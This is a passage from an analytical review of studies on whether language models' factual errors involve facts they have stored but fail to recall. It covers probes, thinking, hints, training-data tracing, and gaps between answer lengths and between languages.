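Language models do worse on obscure facts, and earlier researchers mostly took this to mean that the models had never stored them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages they used with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% from the least-visited pages and 84.6% from the most-visited, a gap of about 21 points.

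As a percentage of all facts in each group, the failures are:

| Gemini 3 Pro, no thinking | Most-visited pages | Least-visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Not encoded | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Encoded but not recalled | 15.3% | 34.7% |
| Known-fact share | 97% | 86% |

The model misses about 24 percentage points more of the facts from the least-visited pages, and recall failures account for 19 of those points. But encoding failures are 11 times as common for these facts, while recall failures are a little over twice as common. Facts the model knows therefore make up a smaller share of its misses on these pages, even though it has more trouble recalling them.

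The scoring rule could still be responsible for the gap widening from 5 points to 21. *When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* rules this out on the grounds that an artefact of scoring should affect both measures equally, but the same drop in accuracy lowers a strict measure more than a lenient one. If the probability of a correct answer fell from 0.95 to 0.85 on every task, with independent results, encoding (the lenient measure) would drop by 2 points, from 99.8% to 97.8%, and recall (the strict one) by 29 points, from 81% to 52%. The results still show that Gemini 3 Pro can supply most of the obscure facts when it has context, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they are simply missing.

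The older view fits small models better. In the three smaller Gemma models, the gap in recall isn't much larger than the gap in encoding.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a theoretical reason to expect errors on rare facts. They start from the task of sorting plausible statements into true and false. Any language model can do this if one counts a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that sorts badly must then also produce false statements:

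error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (number of true statements / number of false ones) − δ

Here δ measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, which is usually small after the original training. A birthday has one true date and 364 false ones, so the middle term is tiny. Birthdays also follow no pattern, so a model can't tell true statements from false ones about birthdays it has never seen.

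Counting the facts that appear exactly once in a text is a standard way to estimate how many others it leaves out. Kalai and colleagues use this idea to derive a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its original training. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

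This is consistent with the Wikipedia results because the two concern different facts. Developers probably give Wikipedia a prominent place in training, and other sources may repeat the contents of a rarely visited page. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that page views are an imperfect guide to how often a fact appears in the training text. The facts they call rare probably appear there much more often than a private person's birthday. Facts that a model has seen once or never should produce many more ignorance errors and a lower known-fact share. The minimum also applies to base models, and later training can teach a model to say "I don't know".

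### What thinking recovers

Thinking adds no outside information, so it gives a separate check on the encoding labels. In the models trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but didn't directly recall. The calculated figures are 64% for GPT-5, 58% for Gemini 3 Pro and 42% for both Gemini 2.5 models. Thinking recovered less than 20% of the facts these models hadn't encoded.

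It helped most where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall by 20 points for facts from the least-visited pages and by 11 points for facts from the most-visited pages. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

The researchers considered three explanations. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that a right one turns up more often. It might let the model work out the answer from other facts, or it might help the model retrieve a fact that it has stored. To test the first, they estimated how likely a model is to get at least a fraction q of n answers right. If it got k of the original n right, this is

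P(K ≥ qn), where K follows a binomial distribution with n tries and success rate k/n

More varied answers should raise this chance for small q, where one right answer is enough, but not for large q, where nearly all must be right. In most of the models trained to think, the chance rose for both small and large q, so greater variety can't fully explain the rise in those models.

The results were different for Gemma 3, which thinks only when prompted to work step by step. With thinking, the three larger models became more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to get most of them right. Thinking recovered only 21% of the encoded facts that the 27-billion-parameter model had failed to recall directly.

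Calderon and colleagues think retrieval is the most likely explanation for the gains in models trained to think, since each fact is a single statement that needs no chain of reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues' experiments with filler text support this. The difference between encoded and non-encoded facts is weaker evidence. For many encoded facts, the models failed only one or two of the four questions and needed only a small improvement to pass, whereas a model that fails even with context probably needs a larger improvement on all four. A slight improvement in answers would then help more with the encoded facts, whether it came from better recall or better guesses. The non-encoded groups are also small. Gemini 3 Pro's has about 40 facts, of which thinking recovered about six.

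### Supplying the first piece of the answer

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested recall by giving each model the first token of the right answer and letting it continue. They used 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, and questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions. They focused on answers of at least two tokens, because otherwise the hint would be the whole answer.

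The first token corrected 22% to 49% of each model's errors. A random token in the same place lowered accuracy in every model, so the gain didn't come from merely starting the answer. The share of errors corrected rose with size across the Gemma 3 models, from 33% at 1 billion parameters to 41% at 4 billion, 43% at 12 billion and 45% at 27 billion. The known-fact share on WikiProfile rises much more steeply with size in this family.

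The hint may also help a model guess. A model told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" could say Paris without knowing the fact. To check this, Sok and colleagues selected questions where the right first token wasn't among the model's likely choices. They gave the model either that token or the first token of another question's answer. Both answers were of the same type, such as cities, and the model had assigned their first tokens about the same probability. The four models tested continued more confidently from the right token on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance.

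Corrected for chance as in the multiple-choice test of drugs and diseases, this result implies that the models recognised the right start on 20% to 33% of these questions. This is evidence that the models had stored some knowledge of answers they would hardly ever have begun by themselves. It also suggests that the models did not detectably favour the right start on most of these questions, and that many of the corrections could be guesses.

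## Evidence from internal states and training data

The two remaining criteria for knowledge don't require the model to give the right answer. One is whether its internal activations contain signs of that answer, and the other is whether the fact appears in its training data.

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, made an early attempt to use a model's internal states to explain why it makes errors on facts it knows and predict when they occur. They collected questions about the same fact, some of which the model answered correctly and others incorrectly, and compared how the model processed them internally.

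### How a probe scores an answer

As a model reads or writes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To build a probe, researchers run the model on many answers they have already marked right or wrong, and record the activations at a chosen token. They then fit a small classifier that predicts the mark from the activations. A common kind uses this formula:

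score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, and w and b are the fitted weights and constant. The score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that the answer is right. Fitting w and b doesn't change the language model.

Orgad and colleagues found that the choice of token matters. In a long reply that names Hartford as the capital of Connecticut, the signal is strongest at "Hartford". They measured the probes by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On TriviaQA, the results were:

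| What the score uses | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| The model's lowest output score for any token of the answer | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| A probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| A probe at the last token of the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The probe at the end of the question uses activations from before the model has written anything, so it gives every answer to the same question the same score. It presumably detects whether the model tends to get the question right. This can be useful for spotting errors, but it can't show that the model has any information about which answer is right.

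### Ranking answers to the same question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, get round this problem by comparing only answers to the same question. They define how well a model knows a fact as

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

A model knows a fact perfectly if K is 1, meaning every right answer scores above every wrong one. The full definition averages K over all wordings of the question, but the researchers used one wording to save computing time.

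Gekhman and colleagues call the scores internal if they come from a probe, and external if they come from probabilities that anyone running the model can observe. They tried three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the model's response when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. They say the model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks answers better than every external score does.

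In one example, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct is asked which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | Model's own verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
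| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model would usually answer "BMW", but the probe ranks the two correct answers above the other four. Knowledge is judged here only by this ranking. All six answers have probe scores below 0.5, so a cutoff at 0.5 would classify them all as wrong.

The example is weaker evidence than it seems because both right answers repeat the word "Volvo" from the question. A crude rule that favours such answers would also rank all eight pairs correctly, and even a random order would do so one time in 15.

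The main experiment covers about 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions on four kinds of fact: who someone is married to, who wrote a work, which company makes a product and which record label represents an artist. The researchers chose these because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, taking one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1 for each question. Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, graded the answers. For 64% of questions, the reference answer wasn't among the samples, so the researchers added it by hand.

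The probe gave a higher average K than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of fact. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For example, if the external score ranked half the pairs correctly, a 40% advantage would mean that the probe ranked 70% correctly. The figure doesn't mean that 40% of the models' knowledge is hidden, or that 40% of their errors are on known facts.

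The best external score always came from asking the model to judge a proposed answer. For Llama, this score performed nearly as well as the probe, which is why Llama's gap is small. Some of the knowledge these models fail to produce when asked a question is therefore not very hidden, since they can judge the answer correct when it is proposed to them.

### Right answers that the model never gives

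All 1,000 sampled answers were wrong on 56% of the questions. In about one in six of these cases, or 9% of all questions, the probe still scored the added reference answer above every wrong one. That 9% falls to 7.2% if the model must also give the reference answer a probability below 1%.

Finding these facts by sampling more would be impractical. An answer with a probability of 0.3% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples, so most of the missing answers must be less likely than that. If the probe is right about these answers, even a very lenient test based on repeated sampling wrongly classifies the facts as unknown.

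Gekhman and colleagues don't report a known-fact share, but their accuracy figures allow an estimate. Suppose that a model counts as knowing a fact if the probe gives a right answer the top score when the list includes the reference answer. The known-fact share is then at least

(accuracy when the probe chooses − greedy accuracy) / (1 − greedy accuracy)

This is a minimum because the probe also misses some questions that greedy decoding gets right, and those misses cancel out some of its successes. The last two columns below apply two knowledge criteria to the same errors:

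| Model | Greedy errors, as a share of all questions | Right in at least one of 1,000 samples | Right answer scores highest on the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 78% | 28% | at least 16% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 81% | 25% | at least 19% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 77% | 35% | at least 6% |

Gemma has the highest share by repeated sampling and the lowest minimum by the probe. It also has the largest gap in K, which shows that the gap is a poor guide to the share. K can be high when the right answer ranks above most of the wrong ones, whereas the last column includes only cases where it ranks first.

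These errors include some refusals, because the prompt told Llama and Mistral to reply "None" if they couldn't answer. The questions are also obscure enough that the models get about four in five wrong, so easier questions could give quite different shares.

### Letting the probe choose

If a probe can find the right answer among a model's samples, it should be able to improve the model's accuracy. Orgad and colleagues tested this by having a probe pick one of the 30 answers to each question. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the benefit depended on the pattern of answers:

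| Pattern over 30 answers | Gain when the probe chooses |
|---|---|
| Mostly right, with some errors | Minimal |
| Mostly the same wrong answer, right at least once | Substantial |
| Two competing answers | Substantial |
| Many answers, right at least once | Substantial |

The gains reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. They were largest where the model's outputs showed no preference for the right answer, which suggests that the activations contain information sampling doesn't use.

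However, those gains apply only to groups of questions where the model struggles but does produce the right answer. Across all the questions in *Inside-Out*, the benefit was much smaller:

| How the answer is chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most common of the 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Sample with the highest probability | 22.3% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
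| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added | 32.0% |
| Any right answer among the samples | 44.3% |

Choosing answers with the probe is 2.5 percentage points more accurate than greedy decoding, but only 1.4 points more accurate than picking the most probable sample. When a right answer was available, the probe chose one only about half the time. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model may have produced many of the missed right answers by guessing. A better probe might also have recognised more of them.

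### What a probe may have learned instead

A probe is a trained model, so it may succeed for reasons unrelated to what the language model knows. It might detect which questions are easy, score answers higher merely because they look plausible, or learn facts from its own training examples.

To avoid the first problem when training the probe, Gekhman and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled at a temperature of 2, so learning which questions the model knows wouldn't help the probe tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers explain why other training methods could mislead a probe, but they didn't test whether those methods do.

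It is harder to rule out that the probe tracks how plausible an answer is rather than whether it is correct. Some earlier researchers trained probes on invented wrong answers that the model would hardly ever give, so a probe could do well just by tracking probability. This is less likely when the wrong answers come from the model itself. Cases where the model never gave the right answer also help test this explanation, because a probe that favoured probable answers would rank the right answer near the bottom.

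The probe could still have learned to favour tidy names in the dataset's style. The right answers in its training examples all matched the dataset's reference answers exactly, while the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, which tends to produce odd or badly formed text. The added reference answers are in the dataset's style too. A good control would be to add reference answers from other questions of the same type, such as the names of other people's spouses, and check that the probe still prefers the right one. Sok and colleagues used the same principle when they compared first tokens from two questions' answers.

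To stop the probe from learning the tested facts, the researchers removed training questions that also appeared in the test. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody was both the subject of a training question and the answer to a test question. Training on 1,000 questions worked almost as well as training on 2,000, which suggests the probe didn't rely on memorising individual facts. But it could still learn general tendencies. For example, many artists share a record label, so a probe might learn that certain labels are often right, even if the model doesn't know who represents a given artist.

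Probes also may not measure truth in general. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets, including quiz questions, maths and film reviews, and tested them on the others. Most probes did better than chance on unfamiliar tasks, but they rarely beat a score based on the model's output alone. When they did, it was mainly because the two tasks needed similar skills, as with two sets of factual questions. A probe trained on one kind of question is therefore a poor basis for estimating the known-fact share on another.

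Nor does a probe's success show that the model can use the information. The steering experiments in *HACK* come closer to testing that.

### Tracing errors to the training text

Instead of examining the model, researchers can look for the fact in its training data. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models and traced some of the false statements back to large text collections. They sort errors into three types:

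- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the training text.
- **Type B:** a false version was in the training text, or the model took a true statement out of context.
- **Type C:** neither was there.

An error can belong to both of the first two types. For example, the web contains accurate reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and false claims that he was born in Kenya.

The evidence that correct facts were present comes mainly from questions about United States senators. One question was whether any senator from Kentucky had attended the University of Pennsylvania. None had, but Mixtral 8x7B named John Breckinridge. For similar false claims from six other models, Ravichander and colleagues looked up where the senator had studied and searched for a Wikipedia article containing that information. They found that the correct information was "commonly present" for the Llama models.

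The other two domains they traced don't give a comparable share:

- **Impossible meetings.** Some prompts asked about a famous meeting between two people whose lives never overlapped. The researchers checked 100 invented meetings from each of three models. An error counted as Type A if the birth and death dates of both people appeared in documents that named them. The two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models were probably not repeating a false story. But knowing the dates isn't the same as knowing that the people never met, which the model would have to work out.
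- **Software packages.** When models wrote programs that relied on packages that don't exist, 38% to 72% of the invented names appeared somewhere in the text collections. These are Type B errors, so the percentages don't measure how often the correct fact was present. Some of the names belonged to files within one project, to outdated packages or to programs in other languages. The counts are small, with 25 to 73 different names per model.

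Only one of the models in these searches, OLMo, has public training data. For the Llama models, the searches covered C4, a large collection of web pages that is a likely source of their training data, and for OpenAI's GPT models they covered a public collection called OpenWebText. A fact found in C4 may not have been in Llama's actual training text. The searches can also miss facts that the text only implies, because they look for facts as the model stated them.

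Even if the search were perfect, a high percentage of Type A errors would not show that the model knew the facts. Suppose a text collection contains an accurate article on 95% of senators. If errors are unrelated to whether an article exists, 95% of them will be Type A, even if the model learned nothing from the articles. The percentage would then reflect only how many senators the collection covers. To learn about the model, researchers would need to compare how often the fact is present when the model is right and when it is wrong. They could also ask the model directly where each senator studied, as Hu and colleagues did with probe questions about scientists.

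The share of errors with the correct fact in the training text (the Type A share) is more useful as an upper limit on the share of errors about facts the model knows. A model can't recall a fact that was never in the text, though it may sometimes infer or guess it. Apart from such cases, the known-fact share should be no higher than the Type A share, and it could be far lower.

### Memorised text that doesn't answer questions

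Allen-Zhu and Li showed in *Physics of Language Models* (2023) that a model can memorise a text and still be unable to answer questions about it. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data.

Each biography had six sentences, giving a person's date and city of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. Anya Briar Forger, for example, studied communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked for Meta Platforms. After training a model on all the biographies, the researchers fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people. They then asked it the same kinds of question about the other half.

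With one biography per person, always in the same order, the model learned the text almost perfectly. It predicted the first token of each detail correctly more than 99% of the time when reading the biographies. But it answered only 9.7% of the questions about people outside the fine-tuning set. A model more than five times as large, trained on the biographies 1,350 times over, did no better. Varying the training text made the difference:

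| Biographies in the training text, per person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five differently worded, in a fixed order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five differently worded, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Every row contains the same facts. A search of the training data would find all of them and classify every error as Type A, whether the model answered 4% of the questions or 97%.

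Allen-Zhu and Li then used probes to find where the model stored each fact. They ran the model on a biography and tested at several points whether its activations already revealed the details still to come. When the model had been trained on one fixed biography per person, a probe identified the employer about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, when its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to all the earlier text, such as the date of birth and the university, and not to the person's name alone. A question that gives only the name lacks most of those cues. When the model had been trained on five varied biographies per person, a probe placed right after the person's name could identify all six details almost perfectly.

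The model with one biography per person would pass a test like Calderon and colleagues' completion test for nearly every fact, so almost all of its errors would count as known-fact errors. Yet fine-tuning on thousands of questions didn't enable it to retrieve the facts from a name, so a new prompt or a second attempt probably wouldn't help either. A developer would have to train the model again on more varied text, much as if the facts were missing.

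It is unclear how often facts are tied to one passage in large commercial models. The web describes well-known people in many different ways. Calderon and colleagues also found that thinking recovers many of the facts that models encode but don't directly recall, which would be hard to explain if those facts were tied to one passage. The problem seems more likely for facts that appear in a single document, or always in the same words.

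Other training text can help a model answer questions about a person even when it has read only one biography of them. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave the model several varied biographies of some people, it also became much better at answering questions about the others. Adding questions to the original training had a similar effect. A model trained at the same time on one biography per person and on questions about half of the people correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half.

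## Long answers, languages and subject areas

Most published estimates come from short questions in English, usually about people, places and trivia. But people also ask models for long explanations, write to them in other languages and use them for professional work. A model that answers a short English question correctly may get the same fact wrong in any of these settings.

### Short and long answers

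In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested whether models get the same facts right in short and long answers. They used OpenAI's o3-mini-high to write questions about 600 Wikipedia articles, half popular and half obscure. Each article got five short questions and one long question covering the same five facts. The long question on the Punic Wars, for example, covers the dates of the first war, the total length of the wars, the two powers that fought, the famous Carthaginian general and the animals he took to Italy.

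The researchers checked the questions by hand and gave them to 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The models used greedy decoding, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers. For almost every model, the short and long answers were both right or both wrong on 73% to 78% of facts. On most of the other facts, only the short answer was right.

A known-fact share also requires the number of facts that a model got wrong both times. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues report a signed score, which is the fraction of facts right in both answers minus the fraction wrong in both. It ranged from −0.01 to −0.51, so every model was wrong twice more often than it was right twice. The missing number follows from the two scores:

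wrong in both = (agreement − signed score) / 2

At 75% agreement, a model with the best signed score gets 38% of facts wrong in both its short and long answers, and a model with the worst gets 63% wrong in both. Suppose that a fact counts as known if the short answer is right, and that the short answer is the right one in at least half of the disagreements. Known facts then account for 25% to 40% of the errors in long answers at the best signed score, and 17% to 28% at the worst.

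These shares could be inflated for two reasons. The grader marked a fact as wrong if the long answer left it out, although an omission is not a hallucination. Some of the disagreement may also come from differences in wording rather than length, since rewording a short question can change the answer. Asking each short question in two wordings would show how much disagreement to expect without a change in length.

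In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51% for the first fact requested in the question to 30% for the fifth. A fact was right 57% of the time after four correct facts in a row, and 24% of the time after three wrong ones. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues conclude that handling several requests at once makes recall harder, and that each success or error makes another more likely. There are simpler explanations for both patterns. The question writer may have started with the most basic fact about each topic, and a model that knows a topic well will produce runs of correct answers without one causing the next. Comparing long-answer and short-answer accuracy at each position would help to separate these effects.

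The researchers also switched off parts of four small Qwen models to find out which parts each answer depended on. The overlap between the parts used for the short and long answers was 0.32 when both answers were right and 0.27 when only one was. The difference is weak evidence of a separate recall problem, because a right and a wrong answer contain different words and would probably depend on somewhat different parts anyway.

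A five-part question is still closer to a quiz than to an essay request, which lets the model choose what to mention. *IUQ* (2026) describes a method that could help test essays. It splits a long answer into single claims, turns each claim into a question, puts the question to the model and uses the replies to measure uncertainty. To find the share of errors that involve known facts, researchers would also have to check each claim against a reference, then count the false ones for which the model gives the right fact when asked directly. *DECK* (2026), which sorts hallucinations by consistency and confidence, limits its main findings to short answers, partly because claims are hard to match across samples that word and order them differently.

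### False claims that models can recognise

Researchers noticed the difference between a claim in an explanation and a direct answer well before these tests. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The models justified every wrong answer, and the researchers then asked the same model about the false claim from its justification in a new conversation.

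GPT-4, for example, said that a senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, and named John P. Hale. Asked separately about Hale's education, it said that he went to Bowdoin College. On average across the three tasks, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The results by task were:

| Task | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: claims recognised as false | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: claims recognised as false |
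|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 339 | 125 (37%) | 374 | 346 (93%) |
| Do these flights connect two cities? | 410 | 396 (97%) | 442 | 417 (94%) |
| Did any senator from this state attend this college? | 153 | 98 (64%) | 435 | 323 (74%) |

Only the senator questions test recall of facts. The prime numbers require arithmetic, and the prompt lists all the flights. The published averages therefore say more about reasoning than about factual knowledge. (The paper prints 68.6% for ChatGPT on senators, but its counts give 64%.)

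Even the senator figures may overstate what the models knew. Every claim the researchers checked in this way was false, so a model inclined to answer "no" would do well without knowing where anyone studied. Naming Bowdoin is much better evidence of knowledge than just answering "no". In another case, GPT-4 repeated its error and said that Willis Smith had graduated from Dartmouth in 1917, although he never attended.

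Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to the models answering before they reason. GPT-4 began with "yes" or "no" 96% of the time and ChatGPT 98% of the time, and each then gave reasons to support its answer. The models made the first error themselves, whereas Simhi and colleagues' snowballing prompt puts false answers before the question. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step", both models got all 500 senator questions right. The right answer to every senator question was "no", so the improvement could have come from greater caution rather than better recall.

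Many newer models can think before answering, but they still make errors on facts they know. In the scientist test by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 made only about a fifth fewer of these errors at its high thinking setting than at its low one.

### Facts known in one language and missed in another

Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, wrote 384 questions about subjects that each had a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages. For example, Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films, has an article only in German, so German speakers can easily find out about him. They translated every question into the other 11 languages, and people checked the questions and translations.

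Their transfer score is the fraction of facts answered correctly in the original language that the model also gets right in another language. If a correct answer in the original language counts as knowing the fact, the known-fact error rate is one minus this score. Goldman and colleagues also report an overall score, the fraction of all questions that are right in both languages. Together the two scores allow an estimate of the known-fact share:

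known = overall / transfer

known-fact share ≥ (known − overall) / (1 − overall)

The second line gives a minimum because it treats every fact missed in the original language as missed in the others too. The results are:

| Model | Right in the original language | Known-fact error rate in other languages | Known-fact share, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64% | 35% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 31% |
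| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 39% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 38% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 60% | 14% |
| Mistral Nemo | 18% | 61% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12% | 77% | 9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9% | 83% | 8% |

The small models get most of the facts they know wrong when asked in another language, but these facts make up a small share of their errors because the models know so few of the answers. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and any refusals count as errors.

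In the Qwen 2.5 family, the transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters and then by only about 7 percentage points in the largest model, which is five times as big. The overall score kept rising, mainly because larger models knew more facts in the original language. A shared alphabet also helped transfer. Gemini 2.0 Pro carried over to Indonesian all the facts it knew in German, but carried over to Japanese only 23.5% of those it knew in Portuguese, though these extremes are based on at most 16 German and 28 Portuguese questions.

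### What a language gap says about stored knowledge

A correct answer in Hindi shows that the model can produce the fact from Hindi text, but not that it has stored the fact in a form it can retrieve when asked in Hebrew. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a model could memorise a biography and still be unable to answer questions about the person. A fact learned in one language might be tied to that language in a similar way.

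Goldman and colleagues tested this by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash hints. Telling it to use its knowledge in other languages raised the transfer score only from 62% to 64%. Naming the right language raised it to 70%, and also giving the title of the Wikipedia article raised it to 76%. The language's name reveals little about the answer, so the gain from it suggests that the model knew some of the facts it had failed to recall. The gain from the title is weaker evidence because a title, such as "Tobias Meister", can contain the answer. When the prompt included the source text, the score reached 96%, so the model had little trouble giving an answer in another language once it had the answer.

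Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, argue that models usually hold the same answer in both languages but give it less reliably in one of them. They drew ten answers per question from GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. When asked in Hindi what year the Indian sports organisation Kreeda Bharti began, Gemini 2.5 Flash confidently gave the right answer, 1992. Its answers in other languages were scattered around that year.

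Combining several answers should bring the two languages closer together if the scatter is random. It did, and methods of this kind raised transfer scores by up to 12 points. Piratla and colleagues estimate that about 90% of *ECLeKTic* questions and 95% of a multiple-choice set fit their explanation. These percentages include questions on which the languages agreed from the start, so they don't mean that 90% of the errors are on known facts. They also measure agreement with the original-language answer, which may be wrong. A model with only a rough idea of when Indian sports organisations began could also produce dates scattered around 1992.

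A more direct test is to have the model work in another language and see which errors disappear. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, did this with six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast. They used the *ECLeKTic* questions and about 18,000 queries from a set called CLIKE, whose facts have Wikipedia coverage in all 13 of its languages. The accuracy gains over a direct answer, in percentage points, were:

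| How the model works towards its answer | *ECLeKTic*, other languages | CLIKE |
|---|---|---|
| In the language of the question | +6 | +7 |
| In English | +9 | +12 |
| In a language it picks after considering where the fact comes from | +15 | +16 |

None of the three methods adds outside information. The last one raised accuracy on *ECLeKTic* to 53%, from an implied starting point of about 38%. The error rate therefore fell from about 62% to 47%, which is a 24% reduction after counting any new errors the method caused. This roughly estimates the share of errors that were on facts the model knew, as measured by one way of rewording, although some of the corrected answers may be better guesses. Diskind and colleagues also allowed up to 13 attempts per question and counted a success if any attempt was right, but they warn that luck can inflate this figure.

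The gains on CLIKE suggest that missing Wikipedia articles don't explain the whole gap. The relevant text for those facts exists in the language of the question, but the models still did better when they went through another language.

Two studies of internal activations trace part of the problem to the model's final layers. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) tested two older open models on 2,619 facts, LLaMA2-7B in up to 12 languages and BLOOM-560M in 7. They converted the activations at each layer into words, as if that layer were the last. When they asked LLaMA2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the English word "Ottawa" ranked first in the middle layers, but the model answered with the Chinese for "Toronto". On average, errors on facts that the models got right in English followed this pattern.

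Wang and colleagues then replaced the last layers with a linear formula fitted on correct answers. LLaMA2's average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% and BLOOM's from 43.2% to 51.7%, which removed about 15% of each model's errors. The formula contains no facts about the individual questions, but it could have learned which answers are common. The researchers also report how much the correct answers overlap between languages, but calculating the share of errors on known facts would also require the number of facts that the model missed in both languages.

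*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) tested how well models judge claims, rather than how well they recall answers. Eight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, rated 1,500 claims as true or false in eight languages. The chance that a true claim scored higher than a false one was, on average, 0.046 greater in English than in the other languages. Based on a comparison with internal probes, the paper attributes 0.026 of this gap to weaker information in the activations and 0.021 to the models making poorer use of the information they had. By this estimate, unused information accounts for a little under half of the gap between languages. Calculating the share of all errors that involve facts the model knows would require the number of misjudged claims that the probe gets right.

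*PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) provides 60,000 facts for testing recall, in matching form in 12 languages. That would be enough to count the facts a model misses in one or both languages of each pair.

### Science, medicine, law and code

There is much less evidence for professional subjects, partly because researchers rarely re-ask the questions that models miss. Kim and colleagues found that 15% of the hallucination papers they reviewed concluded that fixing at least some errors required new knowledge. Most of these papers, 11% of all those reviewed, had not first tried other prompts. Yet when they surveyed researchers who had been first author on such papers, 79% named the availability of knowledge as the most important way to tell hallucinations apart.

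The largest test in science concerns who wrote a paper, not what the paper found. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers in eight fields, including medicine, chemistry and computer science. They scored each list of authors by

error = (false names + missing names) / (correct names + false names + missing names)

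If a paper has four authors and a model gives two of them plus one false name, the error is 60%, because three of the five names are missing or false. For papers with two citations or fewer, the average error was above 98% for every model. For the most cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude. The prompt required a list of names and gave no option to decline, so these rates probably include many forced guesses.

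Zhong and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the correct list of authors and three incorrect lists from the same field. Even for the least cited papers, it recognised the right list 79% of the time, after correction for chance. Since nearly all its open answers about those papers were wrong, counting recognition as knowledge would give a known-fact share of about 79%. The researchers conclude that the model mostly fails to retrieve names it has stored.

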